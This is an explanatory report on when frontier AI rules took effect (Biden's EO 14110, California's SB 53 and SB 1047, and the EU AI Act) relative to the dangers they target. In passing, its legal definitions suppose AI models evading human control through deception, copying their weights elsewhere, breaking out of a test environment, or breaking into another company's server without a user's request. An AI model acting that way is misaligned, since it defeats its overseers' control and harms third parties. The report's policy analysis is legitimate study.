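# When frontier AI laws took effect relative to the capabilities they targeted

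## How to date a law and a capability

Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have written rules for the most capable AI models, the general-purpose systems that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train at great expense and sell as chatbots, coding tools and agents. These rules are a small part of AI law. According to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), US state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects as different as deepfakes and biased decision-making software. The rules for the most capable models differ from the rest because they mostly concern harms that legislators expected but had not yet seen. People therefore argue about whether the rules came too early, too late or on time, and the answer depends a good deal on which dates they pick for the law and the danger.

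### Frontier models and compute thresholds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. That definition changes as the technology improves, so it is awkward to use in a statute, where a company needs to know whether the law covers the model it is about to build. Legislators have mostly used a compute threshold instead, so that the law applies above a set number of training operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). California's SB 53, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The EU's AI Act sets it at 10^25. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition, a model above that threshold is presumed to be a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the EU's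 category for the most capable models, which carry extra duties. A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would therefore fall under the stricter European rules but not under California's.

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Joe Biden issued in October of that year, also set a threshold of 10^26 operations. The order required reports on any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size, running continuously at its theoretical maximum, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold. Real training runs take longer because they are less efficient.

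Training compute is a stand-in for ability. *Recital 111* of the AI Act's preamble describes it as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas the full range of a model's abilities may become clear only after release, when other people begin to use it. State officials must weigh similar practical concerns when they consider revising SB 53's definitions, namely whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

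A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so dangerous models can eventually fall below the threshold, while cheaper hardware pushes unremarkable models over it. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself, and can also designate a model that falls below it. In California, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, the first due by January 2027, and the legislature decides. Biden's order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, presumably because a specialized model can be dangerous at a much smaller size.

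President Donald Trump's June 2026 order, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), leaves it to the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The decision is based on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### The three dangers

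Three dangers recur across these texts. Executive Order 14110 listed them in its definition of the models it covered: a model could make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, or evade human control through deception. SB 53's opening findings name hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The EU's *Recital 110* (European Commission edition) includes the same three. The EU's code of practice for model developers adds a fourth, harmful manipulation, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

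Differences in the laws' wording can change the date at which a dangerous capability arrived. SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Its cyber clause covers attacks that a model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight", while the clause in Biden's order covered models that enable people to attack. If a criminal uses a model to find flaws in a hospital's software and then directs the break-in personally, the danger may well have arrived under the order's wording, but it has not under SB 53's, however bad the damage.

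### Four dates for a law

The proposal date is the day a formal draft becomes public. The enactment date is the day someone signs or formally adopts the law. The application date is the day a duty starts to bind companies, and the enforcement date is the day an authority can compel information, order changes or impose fines. The procedures that determine these dates differ between executive orders, state statutes and EU regulations.

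A US state statute has the simplest timeline. A legislator introduces a bill, both chambers pass it, and the governor signs or vetoes it. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, and it passed the California Senate on 28 May and the Assembly on 12 September before becoming law on 29 September, according to the bill tracker in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). It took effect 94 days later, on 1 January 2026. The state's attorney general enforces its civil penalties, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The statute gives companies no grace period, so it began to apply and became enforceable on the same day.

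A bill can also stall or fail late in the legislative process. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, after the legislature passed it in 2024, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin. SB 1047 therefore has a proposal date but no enactment or effective date. New York's RAISE Act, a similar measure, was still waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's signature in October 2025, according to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation.

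An EU regulation takes longer. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts it, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, amend and adopt it. It then binds companies in every member state directly. The Commission published its AI proposal in 2021, but the rules for frontier models came later, in a chapter on general-purpose models that Parliament and the Council added, according to *AI Act implementation timeline* (Marcelin and Killmayer, 2025). Parliament adopted its position on 13 March 2024 and the Council followed on 21 May, according to the preamble in SpringLex (2024), an online copy of the Act. The Act was signed on 13 June and published on 12 July, according to the official database EUR-Lex. The signature date is the closest match to an American enactment date.

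The Act then entered into force on 1 August 2024, but developers of general-purpose models had no new duties until 2 August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. During the year in between, the obligations applied but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or fine anyone, as Soares (2026) notes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. It can now fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

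A law's application dates can also change after it is passed. An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The current text, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, keeps the 2025 date for general-purpose models, which are a separate category.

An executive order seldom has a separate proposal date, because the president signs it without a vote in Congress and usually without a formal public draft beforehand. Most of its instructions go to federal agencies, with deadlines that run from the day of signature. Executive Order 14110, for instance, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to propose rules for cloud computing providers, and the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how AI might help people make weapons of mass destruction. An order affects companies when an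 agency acts on it, and the agency can compel them only under powers that Congress has already granted. For the cloud rules, Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

An executive order is also easy to revoke, so it can have an end date in addition to the other four dates. Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, according to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

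### Three dates for a capability

Nobody signs a capability into existence, so its dates are softer.

The first is the forecast date, the day someone published a prediction that models would gain the ability (not the day for which they predicted it). Vague warnings about machines escaping control go back many decades, so the forecasts worth dating are those that name an ability and give a year or a probability for it, because they show what legislators could have known.

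The declaration date comes from the developers. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set out in a developer's own safety policy, that triggers stronger safeguards. Large developers used to publish such policies voluntarily, and SB 53 now requires them to describe how they define and assess their thresholds. A developer can declare either that a model has reached a threshold or that the developer cannot rule this out. Developers need the second option because tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it cannot. A model that fails a test may pass later with better prompting or tools.

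A declaration can therefore come before the capability, if a cautious company turns on its safeguards early, or after it, if the company has been running the model internally for months and announces its findings at release. Because each company writes its own thresholds, declarations from different companies are not directly comparable. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that developers' voluntary reporting was uneven.

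The incident date is the day the capability appeared in a real event, outside any test. This is the strongest evidence and usually the latest, since it requires that somebody tried (or a model acted by itself), that the safeguards failed, and that someone noticed. The event may also be discovered late and disclosed later still. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, and it exempts those reports from California's public records law. If a biological weapons incident never happens, as one hopes, a law's lead over the incident date keeps growing, which proves little about the law.

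### The time horizon

Between a forecast and an incident, general measurements of ability help to show how fast models are moving. The best known is the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. It comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI models can do without human help. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task in a collection. They then run the AI agent on the tasks and fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that links the length of a task to the chance of success. In simple form the curve is

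P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls off. When t equals h, P is one half. Take an invented model with a horizon of eight hours and b equal to 1. It would complete two-hour tasks 80 percent of the time and 32-hour tasks 20 percent of the time. The eight hours refer to the human's working time. The model may need a few minutes.

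Time horizon estimates have become less stable as models have improved. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that its task collection was running short of tasks that the best models fail, and that results had grown more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modeling mistake cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those of older models less. Time horizons also measure the three dangers only indirectly. They track how long a task a model can complete, which is more relevant to cyberattacks and loss of control than to whether the model can coach a novice through growing a pathogen.

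### Lead and lag

A law has a lead if its date comes before that of the capability it targets, and a lag if its date comes after. Four legal dates and three capability dates give twelve ways to calculate the gap, and the results may differ.

Take an invented law on AI-enabled cyberattacks. A legislator proposes it in March 2031, the legislature enacts it in October 2031, its duties apply from January 2033, and a regulator can enforce them from January 2034. Researchers had forecast the capability in June 2030. A developer declares its threshold reached in July 2032, and the first real attack comes in May 2033. The results, in months, are these:

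| Legal date | Against the forecast | Against the declaration | Against the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 9 late | 16 early | 26 early |
| Enactment | 16 late | 9 early | 19 early |
| Application | 31 late | 6 late | 4 early |
| Enforcement | 43 late | 18 late | 8 late |

The bill's sponsor and a critic can both be right about its timing, because the law came 19 months before the first attack but no one could enforce it until 18 months after the danger was on record. Which pair of dates to compare depends on the question. Comparing the date the law began to apply with the date the capability was declared shows whether companies had any legal duty when the dangerous models appeared. Comparing the date enforcement began with the date of the incident shows whether an authority could have acted when something went wrong. A law deserves little criticism for coming after the forecast,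 since nearly every law follows a warning. An early law can still be inadequate if it sets its threshold in the wrong place.

These are the dates of the main laws and orders:

| Law | Proposal | Enactment | Application | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | None | 30 October 2023 | In stages, by agency deadlines | Through existing statutes; revoked 20 January 2025 |
| SB 1047 (California) | February 2024 | None; vetoed September 2024 | None | None |
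| AI Act, rules for general-purpose models (EU) | April 2021, with the chapter added later | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | None | 2 June 2026 | Voluntary framework; model definition due 1 August 2026 | None for the voluntary framework |

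## October 2023 to January 2025: Executive Order 14110 and its revocation

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was the first of these rules to place a duty on AI companies, and for almost all of 2024 it was the only one in effect. Most of its 36 pages in the Federal Register deal with other subjects, such as civil rights, workers, privacy and the government's own use of AI. The reporting duty for frontier developers takes up about two pages, in section 4.2, and was fairly light. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department what they were doing, but they did not need a license to train a model or have to run safety tests, and the department gained no power to stop a release.

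### Who had to report, and what

The order called a frontier model a "dual-use foundation model". It defined this as a model with broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and uses in many different contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order gave as examples the weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control described above. A model that met these criteria was covered even if its developer added safeguards.

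Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions that would trigger the reporting duty. Until the Secretary did so, the duty applied to models trained using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. It covered companies developing such a model and those "demonstrating an intent to develop" one, so it could apply before training began.

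A covered company had to describe its current and planned training runs and how it protected them against sophisticated intruders. It had to state who owned and who held the model's weights (the learned numbers, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere) and how it guarded them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model, and what it had done in response.

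The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidance for those tests. Until then, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

The order separately required anyone, including private individuals, who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. These reports could have given earlier warning, since a developer needs the cluster before it can train the model.

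### From a 90-day deadline to a proposed rule

The order relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Specifically, it used the act's power to collect information. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency best known for export controls, noted in its later proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), that the president may obtain information under the act "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. A 2012 executive order had already delegated that power to the Commerce Department.

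The department had 90 days, until 28 January 2024. On 26 January, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use models. Shepardson (2024) reported for Reuters that companies would have 30 days to respond, so answers would have been due around 25 February. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told him that any company unwilling to comply would be "a red flag for me".

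On 29 January, only three days after BIS issued the survey, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that the government had used the DPA to compel developers to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results". The announcement is good evidence that the duty had begun, but not that anyone had yet answered the survey. BIS provided better evidence of answers in September, when it wrote that it had collected information through the survey.

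The order's enactment date is 30 October 2023 and its application date is 26 January 2024. Enforcement also became possible on the application date, because the Defense Production Act already made willful refusal to answer a crime, punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

One survey could not satisfy the order, however, which called for information "on an ongoing basis". BIS published its proposal for a permanent system on 11 September 2024, 317 days after Biden signed the order. It would have worked as follows:

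- Each quarter, a company would email BIS if it was carrying out, or planned within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 operations or the acquisition of a large cluster. A notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October.
- BIS would reply with questions on training, weights, red-team results and other safety matters, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
- The company would have 14 days to complete an incomplete filing, and seven days to answer any follow-up questions.
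- A company with nothing further to report would confirm that every quarter for seven quarters, after which it could stop.

The proposal kept the order's main threshold but counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as the industry does. It also raised the minimum networking speed for a large cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and left biological models to a separate survey. Under its quarterly schedule, a company that settled its plans on 16 April would not have had to report them until 15 July, and could have started training by then.

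BIS took comments until 11 October 2024 and published no final rule in the remaining 101 days before the change of president. Even if it had finished the rule by the end of December, the first quarterly notices would have been due on 15 January 2025, five days before the order ended.

### Which companies reported, and which models crossed the threshold

The names of the companies that answered are not public. The proposed rule doesn't include them, and the DPA forbids the department to publish what companies submit unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defense. The best-known developers probably received the survey, but this is a guess. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and described them all as well-resourced technology companies. That range is strangely wide given that BIS had run a mandatory survey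 eight months earlier, but confidentiality may explain it.

BIS also wrote that the main threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Independent estimates agree. The first model above 10^26 operations in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which released it in February 2025. The order had ended a few weeks before. Epoch, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 operations. These are Epoch AI's estimates for some of the models that companies released before the revocation:

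| Model | Estimated training operations | Share of the 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
| Grok-2 (xAI) | 3.0 × 10^25 | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.6 × 10^25 | 36% |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | 5.0 × 10^25 | 50% |

These figures are not conclusive. Epoch has no estimate for some models of the period, including OpenAI's o1. When developers disclose too little, Epoch estimates training compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by an average factor of 2.2. Its estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra relied partly on benchmark scores, and an underestimate of that size would mean the model was just over the threshold.

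This duty covered training and even plans for training, so the release date is also the wrong one to use. In early January 2025 Musk announced that Grok-3's pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, was complete and had taken ten times the compute of Grok-2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. Ten times Epoch's figure for Grok-2 is 3 × 10^26, so a general-purpose model very probably crossed the threshold while the order was still in force. If the survey reached xAI, the company should have reported the run well before it finished, but whether it did is unknown.

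The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, and at least one model clearly passed it. ESM3, a protein model released in June 2024, took more than 10^24 operations to train, at least ten times the threshold, according to Biohub's *ESM3*. It also has 98 billion parameters, enough to meet the order's size requirement.

The lower limit applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* pointed out that a developer could train on a great deal of biological data and still avoid this limit, provided that other data made up the majority. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations on data that was 40 percent biological would have escaped both limits, even though it used 500 times the biological threshold.

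### The revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) cancels 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda and lists the AI order 59th. Its opening paragraph criticizes diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" but gives no reason related to AI. Trump's side had previewed the move for several months, according to *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), by the law firm Wiley Rein.

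The order lasted 448 days, or 14 months and three weeks. Companies had no duty to report anything for the first 88 days, so the reporting requirement applied for the remaining 360.

The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports, but not the power to do so. Trump's list does not include the 2012 order that delegated the DPA's information powers to the Commerce Department, so BIS could in principle have kept sending surveys. The revocation also did not automatically cancel everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Trump told the directors of the White House's Domestic Policy Council and National Economic Council to review those actions and rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate".

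In January 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who train very large models, and this too was still a proposal when the order ended. The rule's legal basis was a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. In a March 2025 letter to Congress, printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump stated that this emergency remained in effect.

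### What outlasted the order

The US AI Safety Institute survived the order's revocation partly because the order's text does not mention it. The Commerce Department announced the institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, and placed it inside NIST, the agency the order had assigned to work on testing and guidelines. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their major new models before and after release. Those agreements were voluntary and did not depend on section 4.2, so they did not lapse when the order was revoked.

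In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety", but it continued to test models. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommended in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that CAISI lead the testing of biological AI tools, with help from TRAINS, a group of federal agencies that the institute had convened in late 2024. CSIS also warned that the administration's proposed budget cuts threatened both CAISI and NIST. The institute could survive the executive order's revocation because the Commerce Department had created it by its own decision, but it still depends on each year's budget and the next secretary's priorities.

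Other measures that survived the revocation mattered less to frontier developers. Wiley Rein listed four that were still in effect two days later: two White House memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI, and two orders Biden had signed in January 2025, one on data centers and one on cybersecurity. Agencies had also finished studies, which the revocation could not undo. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) mentioned one on the risks and benefits of models whose weights anyone can download.

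Compute thresholds also spread to later rules. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that a January 2025 Commerce Department export rule used one to decide which model weights needed protection. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold as Biden's order. According to the Congressional Research Service, some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order also resemble those in Biden's.

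### The argument over using an executive order

The main argument for an order was speed. Biden needed no vote in Congress, which had passed no law on frontier models, and a mandatory survey followed 88 days after he signed the order. SB 53, which was quick for a statute, took 359 days from introduction to application. The comparison somewhat understates how long the order took, because the 88 days exclude the time officials spent drafting it out of public view. The Center for American Progress (2024), a liberal think tank, argued more generally that the White House should look to its existing powers, including the DPA and emergency economic powers, to address AI's challenges.

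Supporters also thought a government should know what companies are building before deciding how to regulate them. Ben Buchanan, a White House AI adviser, said the administration wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" (Mintz, *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones*, 2024).

Critics replied that the DPA was the wrong law for this. The policy analyst Adam Thierer said the act "is about production — it has it in the title — and not restriction", in a remark quoted in *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, argued that Biden lacked the authority for parts of his order because the act defines "national defense" narrowly and earlier presidents had used it for shortages of physical goods and similar production crises.

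In the proposed rule, the government said that manufacturers of aircraft, tanks, satellites and security software were already building AI into their products, so it needed to know how many American companies could supply the most capable models, how reliable those models were and how well their owners protected them. It said it also needed to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons. The Defense Production Act defines national defense to include homeland security and expressly allows the government to collect information for industry studies.

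Thierer's point seems weak against section 4.2, which restricted nothing. The Mercatus argument is harder to dismiss. A defense study easily justifies asking how many companies are training large models, but it is a less natural reason to require quarterly reports on safety tests indefinitely, particularly when a White House adviser had described the aim as safety before public release. The survey probably had a sound basis and the permanent reporting system a more doubtful one, but the order was revoked before any court had to decide.

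Another complaint was about the burden. Americans for Prosperity, a group that campaigns for smaller government, objected to "miles of red tape" and called AI "a reality, not an emergency" in *AFP Foundation Launches FOIA Investigation of Biden Overreach on AI* (2023). Its foundation sued for government records on 26 January 2024 (*AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach*, 2024) and asked BIS in October to withdraw the proposed rule (Americans for Prosperity, *Defense Production Act*, 2024).

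The evidence does not support this complaint, at least for the reporting duty. BIS estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, about two and a half full-time jobs. Divided among 15 companies, that is roughly 333 hours each, which is trivial for a business that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. The estimate may be low, but even ten times as much work would not have slowed these companies noticeably.

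The burden could have grown as more companies reached the threshold. In May 2025 Epoch projected about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. BIS had also expected an increase and planned to update the threshold.

Some commenters wanted the rule to go further. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that company employees and outside parties also be able to report voluntarily. Under BIS's design, the government would have depended on what each company chose to test and how candidly it described the results.

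The objection that an order is easy to reverse turned out to be right. The order's main threshold lay above every general-purpose model known when it was issued, so most of the benefit of reporting would have come in later years, as developers crossed it. Companies released the first general-purpose models that clearly exceeded the threshold only after the reporting duty had ended. Defenders can fairly answer that the realistic alternative in October 2023 was no duty at all, that 360 days of reporting were better than none, and that a newly elected president ought to be able to change policy quickly.

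## 2024: California's SB 1047 and the veto

Biden's order called for information from frontier developers. The bill that California's legislature debated for most of 2024 would also have required them to take precautions and let the state's attorney general sue those that did not. Senator Scott Wiener published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill, SB 1047, the following February. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, promised "clear, predictable, common-sense safety standards". The Assembly passed the final version on 28 August 2024 and the Senate on 29 August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill still matters for the question of timing because it contains a detailed calendar and its opponents argued openly that California was acting too soon.

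### The models and harms it covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computing power at average cloud prices. Biden's order had the same operations threshold but no cost threshold. A company that spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, would have become the developer of a new covered model.

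The bill's two main conditions, 10^26 training operations and a training cost of $100 million, coincide when 10^18 operations cost one dollar. If that price fell to 50 cents, a training run would need 2 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million, and smaller runs would be exempt. As computing became cheaper, the cost condition would have exempted larger and larger models.

The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from the use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally, recklessly or with gross negligence. Other harms of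 comparable severity also counted, but harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

### What developers would have had to do

The bill would have required developers to do much of the work before training. A developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled. The shutdown duty would not have covered copies that others had downloaded and were running on their own machines.

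The bill would also have required the developer to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have set out how the developer would test whether the model, or a modified copy, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and when the developer would shut the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer would have had to publish a redacted version and show the attorney general the full one on request.

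Before releasing the model or using it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, put safeguards in place and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The bill would have barred both the release and the internal use if an unreasonable risk remained. No agency would have had to approve a release, so the developer would have judged the risk itself, and the attorney general could have challenged that judgment in court.

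After a model's release, the bill required its developer to submit an annual statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, and to undergo an annual audit by an independent third party. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers and required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

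The final bill's legal standard was "reasonable care". An earlier version had required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047* (2024). The final standard was easier to meet because a company can take reasonable care and still be wrong about the risk.

### The definition of a safety incident

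Developers would have had 72 hours to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general, starting when they learned of it or had good reason to believe it had happened. The California Legislature defined this as an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways:

- A model autonomously engages in behavior "other than at the request of a user". An agent that a user asked to tidy a database, and that broke into another company's server instead, would fit this description.
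- Someone steals, misuses, accidentally releases or gains unauthorized access to the model's weights, or the weights "escape". This covers outside thieves, careless staff and a model that copies itself elsewhere.
- Technical or administrative controls fail critically, including those that limit how people can modify the model. A developer might have to report such a failure even if nobody had yet taken advantage of it.
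- Someone makes unauthorized use of a model to cause a critical harm or materially help to cause one.

The first three did not require anyone to have been hurt, so the attorney general could have heard about near misses. But all four depended on the opening condition, and "demonstrably" is very open to argument. If an agent broke out of its test environment and the developer stopped it within an hour, one lawyer could say the escape showed a real weakness in the controls and therefore a higher risk of catastrophe. Another could say the developer had contained it and nothing about it pointed toward mass casualties. The developer would have been the first to decide which reading was right.

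### The calendar if Newsom had signed

The bill gave no general start date. California statutes without one normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so the first duties would have applied 94 days after Newsom vetoed the bill.

| Date | What would have begun |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | Precautions before training, assessments before release, the ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks, incident reports, compliance statements, customer checks and whistleblower protection. The attorney general could sue for court orders and damages. |
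| 1 January 2026 | Annual audits, the nine-member Board of Frontier Models and the main civil penalty |
| By 1 January 2027 | New compute thresholds, binding rules for auditors and guidance on precautions, all updated yearly |

The main penalty would have been a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a $100 million training run, the maximum would have been $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones. The fine would have applied only to violations that caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. A company that only failed to publish its protocol would have risked a court order but not this fine.

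The audits would have started up to a year before the rules for auditors were due, so the first auditors would have relied on whatever counted as best practice. The June version of the bill would have started audits in 2028 and had a new state division accredit the auditors. By August, legislators had moved the start date to 2026 and dropped both the division and the accreditation.

California's Government Operations Agency would have drafted new compute thresholds for the definition of a covered model, and the new board, whose members were to include experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, would have had to approve them. If the agency missed its deadline, the threshold of 10^26 would have stayed in place. Neither body could have changed the $100 million condition, which would have been adjusted automatically for inflation.

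The bill would probably have applied to a model within weeks of taking effect, because xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute, Grok-3 would have met the cost condition unless 10^18 operations cost less than about 22 cents. Because its training began before January, the precautions required before training might not have applied, but the duties required before release should have.

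### Was the danger too distant?

On 15 August 2024, eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the bill was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). They thought it neglected existing problems such as misinformation and sexual deepfakes.

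Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, led the group. She had already made her case in a letter to Wiener on 7 August, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Lofgren wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. She also objected to "premature requirements based on underdeveloped science", because developers did not yet have standardized tests to determine with confidence whether a model might cause a critical harm. These objections are separate, since someone could believe that the danger was a year away and still doubt that anyone knew how to test for it.

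Four days later, Wiener (2024), *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, described the targeted risks as "very tangible", citing new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banking system. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified weapons of mass destruction as a potential threat from their models, and that the biologist Kevin Esvelt expected models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. He added that such harms could be catastrophic without being existential. On deepfakes and misinformation, he said that California's legislature usually deals with problems in separate bills, and listed nine others on AI. Newsom signed 17 AI bills that September, so the complaint that these other harms were neglected is hard to sustain.

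The Assembly committee's analysis was more open about how speculative the danger was. It said the bill concerned models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", with a threshold roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model. It considered it "possible, but unlikely" that the GPT-4 generation could cause a critical harm. To justify acting anyway, it quoted the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which argued that policymaking moves more slowly than AI, that new abilities are hard to predict and that models spread quickly. Waiting for concrete harms would therefore "almost certainly result in regulation being too late".

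The 2024 *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* likewise based its support for SB 1047 on "the next generation of AI" and called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation".

Both sides therefore largely agreed that the worst harms had not happened and that existing models were unlikely to cause them. They disagreed about how much evidence a legislature needs before it acts. The high threshold strengthens the supporters' case, because the main duties would have cost developers nothing until someone planned to train a very large and expensive model. If progress had stalled, the law would have had little effect. But companies would have paid for unnecessary precautions if models had grown and stayed harmless. The committee acknowledged this possibility, which was one reason the bill let the state update the threshold from 2027.

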